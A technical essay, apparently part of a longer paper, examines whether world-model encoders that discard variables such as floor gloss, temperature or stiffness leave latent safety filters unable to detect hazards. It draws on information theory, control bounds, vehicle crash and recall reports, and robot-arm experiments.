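The best argument for the reply applies this theorem to a fire. If the light alone and the smoke alone each reveal the fire, any latent that accounts for the whole dependence between them must contain the fire. But the usual training losses don't require a latent to account for all of that dependence. An encoder trained with hue shifts can ignore the bicycle's colour even though every patch shows it. The patches then share a colour that the latent leaves out, so the latent doesn't mediate between them and the theorem doesn't apply. Even when a fact is easy to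 recover from several parts of an image, the encoder's training determines whether the latent keeps it.

### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Information theorists distinguish redundant, unique and synergistic information, and the reply covers only redundant information. Light and smoke give redundant information about a fire if either alone reveals it. A lamp on a kettle gives unique information if it is the only sign that the kettle is hot. Synergistic information is available only from several variables together. Suppose a crate will slide down either the left or the right chute, and a worker is standing at the foot of one of them, with all four combinations equally likely. Releasing the crate is dangerous if the sides match. Knowing only the crate's side, or only the worker's, leaves the chance of harm at 50%, so both are needed to tell whether releasing the crate is dangerous.

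Extra features make a hazard harder to miss if each one reveals it alone, but easier to miss under synergy, when the hazard shows only in their combination. Suppose an encoder loses each feature independently with probability 0.1. It misses a hazard that has two redundant signs with probability 0.01. If recognizing the hazard requires knowing both which side the crate is on and which side the worker is on, the encoder fails with probability 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, and every further variable it needs makes failure more likely. Collisions are largely of this second kind because they depend on relative positions, as with the white and red balls of Zhu and colleagues.

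The same difficulty limits Jacobsen and colleagues' remedy for excessive invariance, which uses a second classifier to help push label information out of the ignored part of the latent and into the class scores. They prove that the scores then hold all the information about the label, even after certain changes in the kind of picture, but the proof assumes that the ignored part and the scores have no synergy after the change. If the ignored part contained only the worker's side, the second classifier would get no information about the danger from it, because the worker's side alone doesn't predict the danger.

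### An imperfect sign on a wet floor

Suppose splashes appear beside 90% of the wet floors in the hall and never beside dry ones, and the encoder keeps splashes but ignores gloss. The robot then takes the detour when it sees splashes and otherwise drives straight. If the floor is wet 1% of the time, the robot takes the detour in 0.9% of crossings, which adds 0.009 to its expected loss. It slips in 0.1% of crossings, which adds 0.2. The total is 0.209, compared with 1 when the latent contains no sign of water and 0.01 when it includes gloss. Keeping splashes therefore removes about 80% of the expected loss added by ignoring gloss.

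The result depends heavily on how often the sign appears. The table gives the loss under the best policy for each case, with floors wet 1% of the time.

| Share of wet floors with splashes | Expected loss per crossing | Slips per 10,000 crossings |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.209 | 10 |
| 99% | 0.030 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 0.012 | 0.1 |
| 100% | 0.01 | 0 |

Splashes that appear on only half of wet floors don't help the robot here. A floor without splashes is still wet often enough that the robot does best to take the detour every time. When splashes appear on 90% of wet floors, the robot does better to drive straight if it sees none, so it sometimes slips. Its average loss falls because it saves so much time on dry floors, but a person who shares the hall might prefer the robot that never slips.

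An engineer who sets a limit on missed hazards gains less. If the filter may accept at most 2% of wet crossings, and 10% of wet floors have no splashes, it can accept at most a fifth of the crossings without splashes. It therefore still has to refuse about 80% of dry crossings.

### Signs that an encoder loses together

The reply looks much stronger when a hazard has several signs, because the probabilities of losing each one multiply. If an encoder loses each of three signs independently with probability 0.1, it loses all three with probability 0.1³ = 0.001.

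Now suppose that half of each loss comes from a common cause that removes all three signs at once. This cause has probability 0.05, and each sign can also disappear separately with a probability of about 0.05. The chance of losing all three is then about 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05³, or 0.0501, which is about fifty times the chance with independent losses. With ten signs, the chance of losing all of them would still be about 0.05, compared with one in ten billion if the losses were independent. If the three signs were the robot's only evidence of water in the hall, the expected loss would be 0.012 with independent losses and 0.11 with the common cause.

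An encoder can lose several features of a hazard for the same reason, which reliability engineers call common-cause failure. On the SLIM benchmark, LeWorldModel lost the positions of both the disc and the obstacles, probably because so little of the picture responded to the robot's actions. In Karmann and colleagues' golf game, the encoder with an inverse-dynamics loss lost both the moving bars and the moving crosses, neither of which the player controls. An encoder is likely to lose two signs of a hazard together if both are small, still or hard to predict. For example, flickering flames and swirling smoke are both hard to predict, like LeCun's leaves and ripples.

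A 0.05 probability of missing a fire could mean that each robot misses one fire in twenty, or that one encoder design in twenty misses almost every fire. The second reading fits a variable that training has removed from the latent. Every robot with that encoder then misses the same fires, so adding a second robot of the same type provides no protection.

Redundancy can also help a sign of a hazard survive training. The next flicker of a flame is unpredictable, but a fire that is burning now will probably still be burning in the next frame, and its presence helps to predict smoke and a glow on the walls. According to Levy and colleagues, a JEPA's loss favours sets of variables that help to predict one another. Pendharkar's random corner patch did not belong to such a set, so the fact that it was lost in training is weak evidence against the reply. However, redundancy helps only if the training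 recordings include fires, and if fires are very rare, ignoring them adds little to the training loss.

### When one sign satisfies the training loss

An encoder with room for every sign may still keep only one, because redundancy removes the reward for keeping a second. Let Y be the label "fire" or "no fire", A the light and B the smoke. The information that the two signs carry about the label divides as

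I(Y; A, B) = I(Y; A) + I(Y; B | A).

If the light alone reveals every fire in the training data, the last term is zero, and a network that uses only the light can reach the same loss as one that uses both signs. The outcome then depends on which solution the network learns more easily. Networks often rely on the simplest feature that is sufficient, a tendency known as simplicity bias.

Jacobsen and colleagues tested this reply directly by adding a pixel to pictures of handwritten digits that revealed which digit was shown. In the training pictures, either the pixel or the shape was enough to identify the digit. When the pixel was removed, the networks still did better than the 90% error rate of guessing, but they had learned far less about shape than they could have from the pictures. The researchers suggest that classifiers generally rely on a few highly predictive features, citing earlier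 findings that networks depend strongly on statistical regularities in images and less on abstract features such as shape.

Engineers can restore the reward for encoding smoke by adding fires with hidden flames to the training data. Smoke then provides information that flames don't, so I(Y; B | A) is greater than zero. Random recordings may contain few such fires, because the signs of a typical fire occur together.

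This calculation applies to training with labels, which a JEPA doesn't use. But a safety filter that reads the JEPA's latents usually learns from labelled examples, so it may rely on light alone even though the latent also encodes smoke. As with the leaning stack, retraining the filter can correct that error.

### Hazards with one sign

Some hazards show in very few features. An ordinary camera picks up only faint reflections and perhaps a handle from a clean glass door, and almost nothing but the outline of a thin wire across a path. Ultrasound reflects well from glass, so an ultrasonic sensor can provide another sign of the door, but only for robots that carry one.

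A robot with only a camera can detect fewer signs of fire, because the camera doesn't record sound and usually doesn't record heat. Hydrogen burns without smoke and its flame is almost invisible in daylight, so the robot can miss the two remaining signs, flame and smoke, as well.

There is also reason to expect hazards with few signs to be overrepresented among accidents. People notice conspicuous dangers and remove them, fence them off or drive around them, and engineers test for them first. The dangers that remain are more often inconspicuous, and a planner that searches for efficient routes may select for them further.

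### Two trucks across the road

Crash and recall reports on automated driving allow a partial test of the reply, because some of them establish whether a sensor recorded the hazard and what the software did next. The reports concern failures, so they can't show how often a second sign of a hazard prevented a crash. Manufacturers also don't publish their systems' latents, so it is hard to tell whether an encoder discarded the relevant information.

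On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S travelling at 74 miles per hour drove into the side of a semitrailer turning across its lanes, killing the Tesla's driver. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was controlling the speed and steering. A common explanation is that the pale trailer did not stand out against a bright sky, so the camera missed a hazard that had essentially one visible sign.

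*Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates major transport accidents in the United States, gives this explanation little support. It concludes that the system was not designed to identify a truck crossing the car's path and did not identify it. A witness said that sun glare was not a problem, and the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US regulator of vehicle safety, found in track tests that a Tesla Model S avoided most rear-end crashes, but that neither the Tesla nor a Mercedes responded effectively to vehicles crossing its path. None of the manufacturers and suppliers it surveyed said that their emergency braking through the 2016 model year was designed for such crossings.

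The Tesla had both a camera and a radar. Its records contain no sign that the automation detected the truck, and the images that investigators recovered do not cover the crash. It is therefore impossible to tell whether the truck was missing from the sensor data, disappeared in the vision software or failed to meet a later rule. One such rule allowed emergency braking for an object that the software couldn't classify as a vehicle only if both the camera and the radar detected it.

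A second crash provides better evidence on that rule. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes how a Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot active struck a crossing trailer at Delray Beach, Florida, on 1 March 2019, killing the Tesla's driver. The crash happened just before dawn, so a bright sky was not a factor. The trailer had amber marker lights and strips of red-and-white reflective tape along its sides, and video from the car's forward camera shows the truck.

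The camera had therefore recorded the hazard. According to Tesla, the vision system did not consistently detect and track the truck, and none of its detections ever matched the radar data. Emergency braking required the two to agree, so the system discarded any intermittent detections from the vision software. The inconsistent detection resembles encoder loss, though the vision software may have kept the truck in its latents and misread it later. Discarding the detections was an error of the rule that combines the sensors. NTSB also notes that this emergency braking system, like the 2016 one, was not designed for crossing traffic, so a match might not have prevented the crash.

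If a system reacts only when every sign of a hazard is detected, missing any one sign means missing the hazard. Suppose a car's camera and radar each miss 10% of hazards and raise a false alarm in 1% of safe cases, independently. A car that brakes when either sensor detects something misses 1% of hazards and brakes needlessly in about 2% of safe cases. A car that requires both misses 19% of hazards but brakes needlessly in only 0.01% of safe cases. Needless braking at high speed is itself dangerous, so an engineer may have good reasons to require agreement even though the car will miss more hazards.

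### Glare, fog and dust

A single cause can weaken several signs of a hazard at once, as later Teslas illustrate. A camera can record the shape, lamps, shadow and characteristic motion of a car ahead. In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone, so glare or dust in front of the cameras can weaken all four signs together.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) identifies nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which Tesla's Full Self-Driving system was in use and visibility was poor. In crashes identified through Tesla's responses, the system either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The cars also had software meant to detect poor visibility, but it warned the driver only immediately before impact or not at all. This software depends on the same view of the road, so the conditions that hide a hazard can also affect it. Tesla's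 analysis suggests that a later update to the software might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

If glare saturated the image, these losses may have occurred before any encoder was involved. Tesla said in 2025 that it had developed a "direct photon-counting" method that eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. If it works, the sensors had been recording more in glare than earlier software used. The investigation was still open in July 2026, when NHTSA asked Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) for material on the limits of vision-only sensing, including everything related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". Radar works at a wavelength that glare doesn't affect and fog affects little, so it would probably have removed much of the common cause.

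### Chains, cones and flood water

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has recalled its software for several faults that are relevant to the reply. One resembles the case of the thin chain across a loading bay. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo lists seven collisions with chains or gates between December 2022 and April 2024, and nine more with similar barriers during 2024. Nobody was hurt. NHTSA closed a wider investigation into Waymo in July 2025 without further action, citing this recall among its reasons, according to The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025).

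Gates are much larger than chains and usually have posts and hinges, so small size alone cannot explain all the collisions. Waymo attributes them to how its system detected the object or how it responded, without specifying which, and does not identify the sensors involved. The encoder may therefore have discarded information about the barriers, but this is unproven. Waymo greatly reduced the risk of such collisions by changing only the software, which suggests that the sensors had usually recorded enough to detect the barriers and that the fault lay in how the software processed the data.

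Construction zones have redundant signs by design, yet Waymo's cars entered several of them in 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs without recognising them six times in April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo attributes the May events to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both. If a car detects the cones and still drives between them, the error is in its decision, and more signs might not prevent it. Seven such events in one day also show that errors are far from independent among cars that run the same software.

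The clearest case of an error made after encoding occurred on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. An encoder with fewer invariances would not have prevented this error, because the system had already detected the possible hazard. As an interim remedy, Waymo used evidence from outside the scene, applying weather-related restrictions and map changes to keep driverless cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding.

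## The reply that ignored variables can be inferred from retained ones

Waymo's interim remedy for flooded roads relied on weather and maps, which are correlated with deep water but not caused by it. A defender of learned invariance can similarly argue that even if a latent omits the variable that makes an action dangerous, a filter may be able to infer it from variables the latent retains.

The correlation reply requires only a regular link between the discarded variable and something in the latent, whereas the redundancy reply requires the hazard to produce a sign that the encoder keeps. These variables may occur together, often because they share a cause, as with frost on the verge and ice on the road. Or the discarded variable may affect a retained one later, as when ice makes the wheels slip. A filter has to remember earlier latents and actions to use this later effect. Two states that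 share a latent now may lead to different latents a second later, and the filter can then tell them apart.

Engineers who estimate tyre grip use both kinds of link. *Online Slip Detection and Friction Coefficient Estimation for Autonomous Racing* (Oeltjen, Sobolewski and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes cause-based methods, which examine the road surface with cameras, lasers or microphones, from effect-based methods, which use the car's own motion. Cause-based methods usually give only coarse estimates. Effect-based methods tend to be more accurate, but many depend on a model of the car or its tyres.

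### A clock that predicts wet floors

Suppose the delivery robot's encoder discards gloss but its latent includes the time of day. Cleaners mop the hall in the evening, so 90% of wet crossings fall within one hour, which accounts for 5% of all crossings. As before, the floor is wet in 1% of all crossings, a slip delays the robot by 200 minutes, and a detour delays it by 1.

During the mopping hour, the floor is wet in 18% of crossings, compared with about 0.1% at other times. The robot's best policy is to take the detour during that hour and drive straight otherwise. Its detours add 0.05 to the expected loss per crossing and its remaining slips add 0.2, for a total of 0.25. The expected loss is 1 without the clock and 0.01 with gloss.

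The clock therefore removes about three quarters of the loss that ignoring gloss adds, even though 82% of the detours in the mopping hour are unnecessary. The benefit lasts only while the cleaners keep the same hours.

### Recovering a variable from its effects

In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz and colleagues work out exactly when later effects are enough. Their simplest system has two variables:

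ẋ₁ = u + c x₂

ẋ₂ = b x₁ − a x₂

A dot marks a rate of change, and u is the action. The encoder keeps x₁ and drops x₂. For example, x₁ could be a drone's speed and x₂ how far its battery is above normal temperature. Flying faster heats the battery (b), the battery cools by itself (a), and a hot battery changes the thrust (c). True safety is h = 1 − x₁ − ℓx₂, where ℓ is positive and a negative h means failure. The drone can fail because it flies too fast or because its battery gets too hot.

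If c is not zero, rearranging the first equation gives x₂ = (ẋ₁ − u)/c. A filter that tracks the speed and the actions can calculate the temperature, even though the encoder dropped it. But dividing by a small c amplifies noise. If the measured acceleration is off by 0.1, the inferred temperature is off by 0.1 when c = 1 and by 10 when c = 0.01.

Averaging many measurements reduces this error but takes time. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) surveys the theory of how quickly any method can detect a change in a signal. When false alarms are rare, the average delay is at least about |log α| / D measurements, where α is the rate of false alarms per measurement and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, expresses how different the measurements are after the change. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ and a shift of cx₂, D = (cx₂)²/(2σ²).

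If the filter is allowed one false alarm per 1,000 measurements, it needs about 14 measurements to detect a shift as large as the noise. Halving the shift quadruples the delay, so a shift a tenth as large takes about 1,400 measurements, or more than two minutes at ten measurements per second.

The calculation changes if the hidden variable grows by itself, because its trace grows too. Suppose the battery's excess temperature doubles every ten seconds. If c is half as large, the battery leaves the same trace ten seconds later, when its excess temperature is twice as high. A link 100 times weaker delays the alarm by only about 66 seconds, but by then the excess temperature is 100 times as high. Mootz and colleagues leave open how these quantities scale for a learned encoder when the trace becomes very faint.

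### Balancing a stick while looking at the hand

*Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (Leong and Doyle, 2016) analyses a case where an unstable variable can barely affect what is observed. A person balancing a stick on one palm has to correct its tilt, which otherwise grows. When the stick tilts, its upper part moves a lot but a point close to the hand barely moves, so someone looking at that point gets little information about the tilt.

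Leong and Doyle prove a lower bound on how much the errors in what the person sees grow, in the worst case, through the corrections that follow:

amplification ≥ e^(τp) × |(p + q)/(p − q)|

Here p is the rate at which the tilt grows, and τ is the delay between seeing and moving. q depends on where the person looks. For a light stick, q approaches p as the gaze moves down to the hand, so the bound grows without limit. No strategy for moving the hand can beat this bound. The table applies it to a light stick 1.5 metres long. In the first row the second factor equals 1, leaving only the effect of the delay.

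| Height of gaze above the hand | Delay of 0.3 s | Delay of 0.6 s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 2.6 | 6.5 |
| 0.5 m | 15 | 38 |
| 0.1 m | 97 | 249 |

When the gaze is close to the hand, halving its height roughly doubles the amplification, just as halving c does for the drone. At 10 centimetres, the tilt can still be recovered in principle, but hardly anyone could balance a stick that way.

### Hidden variables that settle by themselves

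If c = 0, the battery's temperature has no effect on the speed, and no filter can recover the temperature from the latent. This can still be acceptable if a is positive, because the battery then cools by itself and its temperature stays within limits as long as the speed does. A filter can assume the worst temperature within those limits and keep a safety margin.

Mootz and colleagues call the size of this margin the fibre defect. For each latent z, choose one reference state x_z on its fibre. The fibre defect D(z) is the largest amount by which true safety can fall below its value at the reference state, among all states on the fibre that the robot can reach:

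D(z) = sup [h(x_z) − h(x)]

Now suppose a filter relies on a latent safety score φ(z) that never exceeds true safety at the reference state. For every reachable state x with latent z,

h(x) ≥ h(x_z) − D(z) ≥ φ(z) − D(z).

The world model's prediction error requires a second margin. The filter chooses actions so that, according to the model, the score never falls faster than at the rate αφ. Let γ be the largest difference between the predicted and the true motion of the latent, and let L be the most that the score can change per unit of latent. The score can then fall faster than the filter intends by up to Lγ. If it starts above −Lγ/α it stays above, because at that value the permitted fall is zero. Writing D̄ for the largest fibre defect over all reachable latents gives the transfer bound:

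h(x) ≥ −(Lγ/α + D̄)

True safety can fall below zero by at most the margin for prediction error plus the margin for what the encoder merged. To rule out failure, an engineer has to build both margins into the score, and the robot must still be able to satisfy the stricter condition.

In one example, Mootz and colleagues hold x₁ at 0.5, so their score, φ = 1 − x₁, also stays at 0.5. The hidden variable starts between −0.5 and 0.8, with b = 1 and ℓ = 0.5. The values in the table come from their formula, with x₂ = 0 as the reference state.

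| Rate of cooling a | Limit of x₂ | Fibre defect | Lowest true safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 2.5 | −2 |

The latent score is the same in every row, so a filter that relies on it alone cannot distinguish a battery that cools quickly from one that overheats.

A strict correlation reduces the fibre defect because the defect depends only on reachable states. If the battery could get hot only at high speed, the fibres for low speeds would contain no hot states. A correlation with exceptions doesn't help, since one reachable exception keeps the defect at its full size. In the hall, the robot can use the clock to avoid most of the added loss, but the floor can still be wet outside the mopping hour, so the defect is as large as before. The transfer bound is therefore the right tool for a guarantee, but expected loss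 better measures the benefit of an imperfect correlation.

### A failure with no prediction error

The margin becomes infinite if the hidden variable leaves no trace, grows by itself and can do unlimited harm. Let c = 0, a = −1 and ℓ = 0.5, with both the action and x₁ held at zero. Then h stays at 1 forever if x₂ starts at zero, but if x₂ starts at 0.01, it grows as 0.01eᵗ and h reaches zero after about 5.3 seconds.

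The latent is zero throughout in both cases. The world model correctly predicts that the speed changes only through the action, so its prediction error stays at zero while the battery overheats. A certificate is a latent score that never exceeds true safety in any reachable state. Mootz and colleagues prove that none exists for this system, because the score would have to be lower than every number.

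All three conditions matter. If the harm levels off, so that x₂ can lower h by at most ℓ, a margin of ℓ is enough even though x₂ keeps growing.

Control theorists call a system detectable if every part of its state that doesn't affect the measurements decays to zero on its own, but a safety filter can work under a weaker condition. For linear systems, and under some conditions that keep the visible part of the state bounded, Mootz and colleagues prove that a finite margin is enough if true safety doesn't depend on any part that grows without affecting the measurements. If safety does depend on such a part, no continuous certificate exists. An engineer who has a linear model of the robot can check whether it does before training a filter.

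They also give a mechanical example, a pole balanced on a cart that must stay on a 4-metre track. The encoder keeps the pole's angle and rate of turning but drops the cart's position and speed. In two simulated runs, the pole started at the same tilt, but one cart started at rest in the middle and the other 1.5 metres away, moving outwards. The latents and prediction errors were identical in the two runs, yet the carts ran off opposite ends of the track after 9.0 and 1.8 seconds. Such gaps can arise in ordinary training, since Toso and colleagues proved that a JEPA's loss can be at its minimum even when every unstable mode is missing.

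Prediction error was also a poor guide for learned encoders. Mootz and colleagues trained 60 small encoders on the cart and pole, half of them with an extra loss that made the cart's position recoverable. That half had a slightly higher average prediction error, but its median estimated fibre defect was 0.03, compared with 0.80 for the other half. The estimated margins made a guarantee possible for 29 of the 30 encoders trained with the extra loss and for none of the others.

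But 59 of the 60 encoders kept the cart on the track, so the lack of a guarantee doesn't mean an accident is likely. With the other encoder, the cart reached the end of the track in a run where the latent safety score was still 0.26.

### Melting wax

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* tests an imperfect correlation between the appearance of wax and its temperature on a real robot arm. The arm holds a pan of wax over a hotplate and must keep the wax from exceeding 72 °C. An ordinary camera doesn't record temperature, but overheated wax has often visibly melted.

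The filters follow a design from Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*. A classifier gives each latent a score s(z), which is negative for a failure. The filter then learns a value

V(z) = min{ s(z), max V(z′) },

where z′ is the predicted next latent and the maximum is over the available actions. V(z) is the worst score that the robot will meet if it acts as safely as possible from now on. When V gets close to zero, a backup policy takes over. Both V and the backup policy come from situations that the world model predicts, so the robot tries to avoid failure only "in its representation of the world", as Nakamura and colleagues put it. In their experiments, such a filter reduced the safety failures of an imitation-trained policy by 63.6%.

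For the wax, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy compared three world models. One used only the camera, and another also used an infrared camera, which records heat. The third used only the camera when the robot was working, but during training it also had to reconstruct the infrared images. The first row of the table gives a lower estimate of how much a single encoded observation reduces the uncertainty about overheating. The temperatures are approximate and were converted from the brightness of the infrared image.

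| | Camera only | Camera and infrared | Infrared in training only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about overheating | 22% | 85% | 15% |
| Trials in which the robot lifted the pan | 3 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Temperature when the filter intervened | 69 ± 6 °C | 71 ± 1.5 °C | 67 ± 4 °C |

The correlation is weak, though plain accuracy would have made it look stronger. A linear probe classified 87% of the encoded camera images correctly, largely because the wax was safe in most of them. When safe and overheated wax counted equally, the probe's accuracy was 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

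The camera-only filter failed in 17 of 20 trials, even though on average it intervened before the wax reached the limit. Its backup policy then left the pan on the hotplate. The camera-only world model poorly predicted the effects of lifting the pan. In one recorded lift, it predicted overheating that did not happen. Across the test sequences, it wrongly predicted overheating in 15% of cases, compared with less than 1% for the model with infrared. The weak correlation therefore affected the choice of a safe action as well as the detection of danger.

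Infrared supervision fixed the choice of action without improving detection. It could not add information that the camera doesn't record, and the estimate stayed low, at 15%. But the backup policy now lifted the pan in all 20 trials, probably because the model learned from predicting infrared images that wax cools when the pan leaves the hotplate. However, this filter was more cautious than the one with an infrared camera, intervening earlier and at more variable temperatures.

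### A bottle that may be full of rice

In the second test, the arm must tilt an opaque bottle over a plate without spilling rice. The camera shows a spill once it has happened, but not whether the bottle is full. A touch sensor on the robot's finger provides some evidence about the contents. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model predicted a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused a spill. The model with touch made this mistake only once.

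Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy made the camera-only model's filter stricter without retraining the model with touch data. They used conformal calibration, which uses recorded hazards to set a threshold at which the filter should miss a new hazard with at most a chosen probability, here about 12%. The camera-only filter then had to block any movement with a predicted spill probability of 2% or more. With touch, the threshold was 24%.

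Each robot spilled rice in 7 of 50 trials with a full bottle. With an empty bottle, when pouring was harmless, the robot with touch poured in 30 of 50 trials and the camera-only robot in 9. In their study of conservatism, Mootz and colleagues explain this pattern by noting that calibration gives a poor classifier the same limit on missed hazards as a good one, but the poor classifier typically refuses more safe actions.

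### When the encoder loses the variable

In both experiments, the sensor lost the variable, not the encoder. The filter has to work from the latent either way, so a weak correlation should have similar effects when an encoder loses the variable.

The remedies differ because an image may still contain what the encoder discarded. An encoder can also discard the evidence from which an ignored variable could be inferred. The camera-only wax model was trained to reconstruct images, which rewarded keeping the look of melted wax. An encoder that ignored colour and texture might have kept less than 22% of the information about overheating.

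Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured such losses in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*. In their simulation, a robot finger pushes objects that look identical but differ in mass, drag and stiffness. They scored each readout by R², which is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for always guessing the average. A network trained directly on the images, touch readings and finger motion scored 0.78 for stiffness. A linear probe recovered nothing about stiffness (−0.01) from a world model that received the same data but learned only to predict future latents.

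Another model was trained to predict touch readings without receiving them as input, and it scored 0.43. The images and actions therefore contained some information about stiffness, which ordinary training had removed or made hard to read. Unlike with the wax, supervision from an extra sensor improved what a camera-only latent contained.

On recordings from a real robot, an untrained encoder that received force readings scored 0.91 for recovering the force at the robot's wrist. Training it only to predict future latents reduced the score to −0.16, while training it to predict force and position as well kept the score at 0.88. However, a camera-only model trained to predict force and position scored −0.21 on new tasks, so supervision could not replace the force sensor there. The images were greyscale and only 96 pixels wide, and may have contained too little information about the force.

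A variable may not improve a model's predictions even if a probe can read it from the latent. One of Tan and colleagues' models encoded an object's drag almost perfectly, yet it predicted that objects with more drag would glide further. A filter that relied on this model's predictions would make the wrong correction.

### Evidence that comes too late

An ignored variable can be strongly linked to a retained one, and the link can still reveal the hazard too late. Ojala (2026) notes in *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* that a car's motion generally reveals the available grip only when the tyres reach their limit. Below that limit, a car moves much the same on ice as on asphalt.

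Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second towards a bend. The friction coefficient is 0.5 on wet asphalt and 0.1 on ice, so the car needs 41 metres to stop on the asphalt and 204 metres on the ice. If the road is icy and the driver brakes 50 metres before the bend, the ice can be inferred at once from how the wheels behave, but the car still enters the bend at more than 17 metres per second.

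Ojala's method estimates grip after the drive, from the moments when the tyres were at their limit. In a simulated drive with deliberately harsh braking and steering, its average error was 0.050, half that of the best method that worked during the drive. Ojala expects larger errors in ordinary driving, where tyres reach the limit less often. Cars could share such estimates so that a later driver knows about the ice before braking, but only if an earlier car has already reached the limit there.

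A robot can also get the evidence early by running a test. Braking briefly at 2 metres per second squared on a straight, empty stretch requires a friction coefficient of about 0.2, so the tyres hold on the asphalt and slip on the ice. Jin and Chou (2026), in *IMPULSE*, tested this idea with simulated blocks that looked identical but differed in elasticity, friction and how hard they were to rotate. Before each prediction, the system recorded how the block moved in three short test pushes. This reduced the error in predicting the scene's features one second ahead by about 12% and roughly halved the error in the block's position.

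The test pushes made no difference to predictions 0.2 seconds ahead, when the pusher had only just touched many of the blocks. The hidden properties affect the motion only after contact, so without a test the robot would learn about them only during the push that might do harm. Three test pushes achieved about half the improvement that came from giving the model the true physical properties, and more pushes brought no further gain. The test also has to be safe, which it isn't for a stack of crates about to fall.

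Training on late evidence can even produce a filter that avoids the evidence rather than the harm. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy simulated a vehicle that overheats in a hot zone but shows burns on camera only after it leaves. The camera-only filter kept the vehicle in the zone, where it went on overheating but never looked burnt. The filter with infrared drove the vehicle out before it overheated.

### How strong a link has to be

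Whether an imperfect correlation is strong enough depends on how harmful a missed hazard would be. Let r be the chance of a hazard when the retained variables indicate safety, S the loss from the hazard, and d the loss from the backup action. Accepting the risk is better on average only if rS < d, or r < d/S.

In the hall, r is about 0.1% outside the mopping hour. If a slip is as bad as a 200-minute delay, the limit is 0.5% and the clock is good enough. If a slip is as bad as a 2,000-minute delay, because it may injure someone, the limit falls to 0.05%. The robot then does best to take the detour every time, so the clock doesn't help it decide.

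A measure of information can't by itself show whether a retained variable is an adequate substitute for an ignored one. The clock provides 44% of the information about whether the floor is wet, twice the share that the camera provided about the wax. That figure would be the same however harmful a slip was.

The evidence also has to arrive while the backup can still prevent the harm. Suppose the drone's filter can detect an unexplained change in acceleration of 0.1, and the battery is beyond saving once x₂ reaches 5. The filter detects the change before then only if c is greater than 0.02. If x₂ doubles every ten seconds and landing takes 20 seconds, the alarm has to come before x₂ reaches 1.25, so c has to be greater than 0.08. Waiting for more measurements would make the alarm more reliable but would use up time the drone needs to land.

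An engineer can't check any of this from the latents alone, because they don't contain the ignored variable. The engineer needs recordings in which another instrument measured that variable, as the infrared camera did for the wax. To make such recordings, someone has to suspect beforehand that the variable matters.

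## Whether planning and changed conditions lead to unseen hazards

Both replies depend on figures from recordings in which a second instrument measured the ignored variable, for example that splashes accompany 90% of wet floors, or that 90% of wet crossings fall within one hour. These recordings cover only the actions and conditions present when they were made. A robot in use can meet a different mix of hazards, because its planner searches for actions that look good and because its surroundings change.

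### One plan in a thousand

Suppose a delivery robot compares 1,000 routes through a warehouse. On one route, cleaners have just mopped an aisle and left the floor wet. They moved the trolleys out first, so this aisle is also the emptiest. The robot's encoder keeps information about trolleys but discards the floor's gloss. The predicted time is 8 minutes through the mopped aisle and at least 9 minutes on every other route, but a slip would delay the robot by 200 minutes.

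If the robot chose its route at random, it would slip on one trip in 1,000 and lose an average of 0.2 minutes per trip. But it chooses the route with the lowest predicted time, so it takes the mopped aisle every time and loses 200 minutes to save 1. The search works correctly, but the predicted times leave out the delay from slipping because a mopped aisle and an equally empty dry one have the same latent.

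Most planners sample plans instead of listing them all. If one possible plan in 1,000 carries the hazard and looks best, a random sample of 300 plans has a 26% chance of including such a plan, and a sample of 9,000 almost certainly includes one. LeWorldModel searches with the cross-entropy method (CEM), which often evaluates 9,000 plans in 30 rounds of 300. Each round's samples depend on the previous round's results, so these probabilities are only a rough guide, but a longer search generally makes the robot more likely to find the mopped aisle.

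The planner favours a hazardous plan only if the unseen hazard tends to come with a lower predicted cost. Suppose the predicted costs of 999 safe plans follow a bell curve, and the predicted cost of one hazardous plan comes from the same curve shifted by some number of standard deviations. The table gives the chance that the hazardous plan has the lowest predicted cost.

| Apparent advantage of the hazardous plan | Chance that the planner chooses it |
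|---|---|
| −1 standard deviation | 0.0025% |
| None | 0.1% |
| 1 standard deviation | 1.7% |
| 2 standard deviations | 12% |
| 3 standard deviations | 41% |

If the hazard comes with no apparent advantage or disadvantage, the planner chooses it exactly as often as a random choice would. If it comes with an apparent disadvantage, as when the cleaners leave their buckets in the aisle, planning protects the robot. Whether hazards more often come with an apparent advantage or a disadvantage probably depends on the workplace. People keep clear of dangerous places, so those places look free, and precautions take time, so plans without them look fast. But people also put barriers around hazards, which make a route look slow.

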